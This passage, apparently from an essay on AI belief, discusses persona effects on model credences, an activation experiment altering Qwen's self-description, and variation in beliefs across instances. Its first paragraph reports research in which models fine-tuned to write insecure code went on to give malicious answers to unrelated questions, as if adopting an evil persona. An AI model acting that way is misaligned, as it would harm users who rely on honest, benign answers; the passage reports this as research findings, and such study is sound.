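Beckmann and Butlin also think a model's personas matter. Researchers have trained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, as if they had adopted an evil persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that even a model's internal representations of "true" and "false" can depend on its persona. If so, a probe might find a belief that belongs to one persona but not to another in the same model.

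A model's descriptions of itself can also depend on these states. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but moved the activations that Qwen had stored for its earlier replies towards those of an ordinary assistant. They then asked ten times who it was. With the original activations, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the altered ones it called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that something besides the transcript connects a model with what it said earlier.

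Smolin and Wilder tested how far beliefs vary between instances. They had two models reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without asking for a number. They then continued each line of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time. The line of reasoning an answer followed accounted for about half of the variation among the 25 answers to a case. In a further experiment, answers from one line of reasoning predicted decisions from another to some extent, but they usually predicted decisions from the same line better.

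So instances of one model tend to have similar credences, but they can come to differ by thinking the matter through. The figure of one half leaves out everything on which the instances agreed from the start, such as that one patient is in much greater danger than another, so it doesn't mean that half of a belief belongs to the model and half to the instance. Similarly, a juror who went over the evidence again from the beginning might notice different things and reach a different verdict. But she deliberates only once, whereas researchers can run a model's deliberation many times from the same starting point, without giving any instance the others' conclusions.

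How stable a model's beliefs are depends partly on whether we ascribe them to the model or to each instance of it, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation. Suppose a user asks a model about a Werewolf game on Monday, and it answers that Jamie is probably a werewolf. On Tuesday she gives it the same transcript in a new conversation, and it answers that Jamie probably isn't. If the believer is the model, it has contradicted itself without any new evidence, and it fails Schwitzgebel's condition of stability. If the believer is the instance, two believers have disagreed, and each may have a stable belief. Monday's "I believe that Jamie is a werewolf" could then be true, but it would be only weak evidence of what the user will hear on Tuesday.
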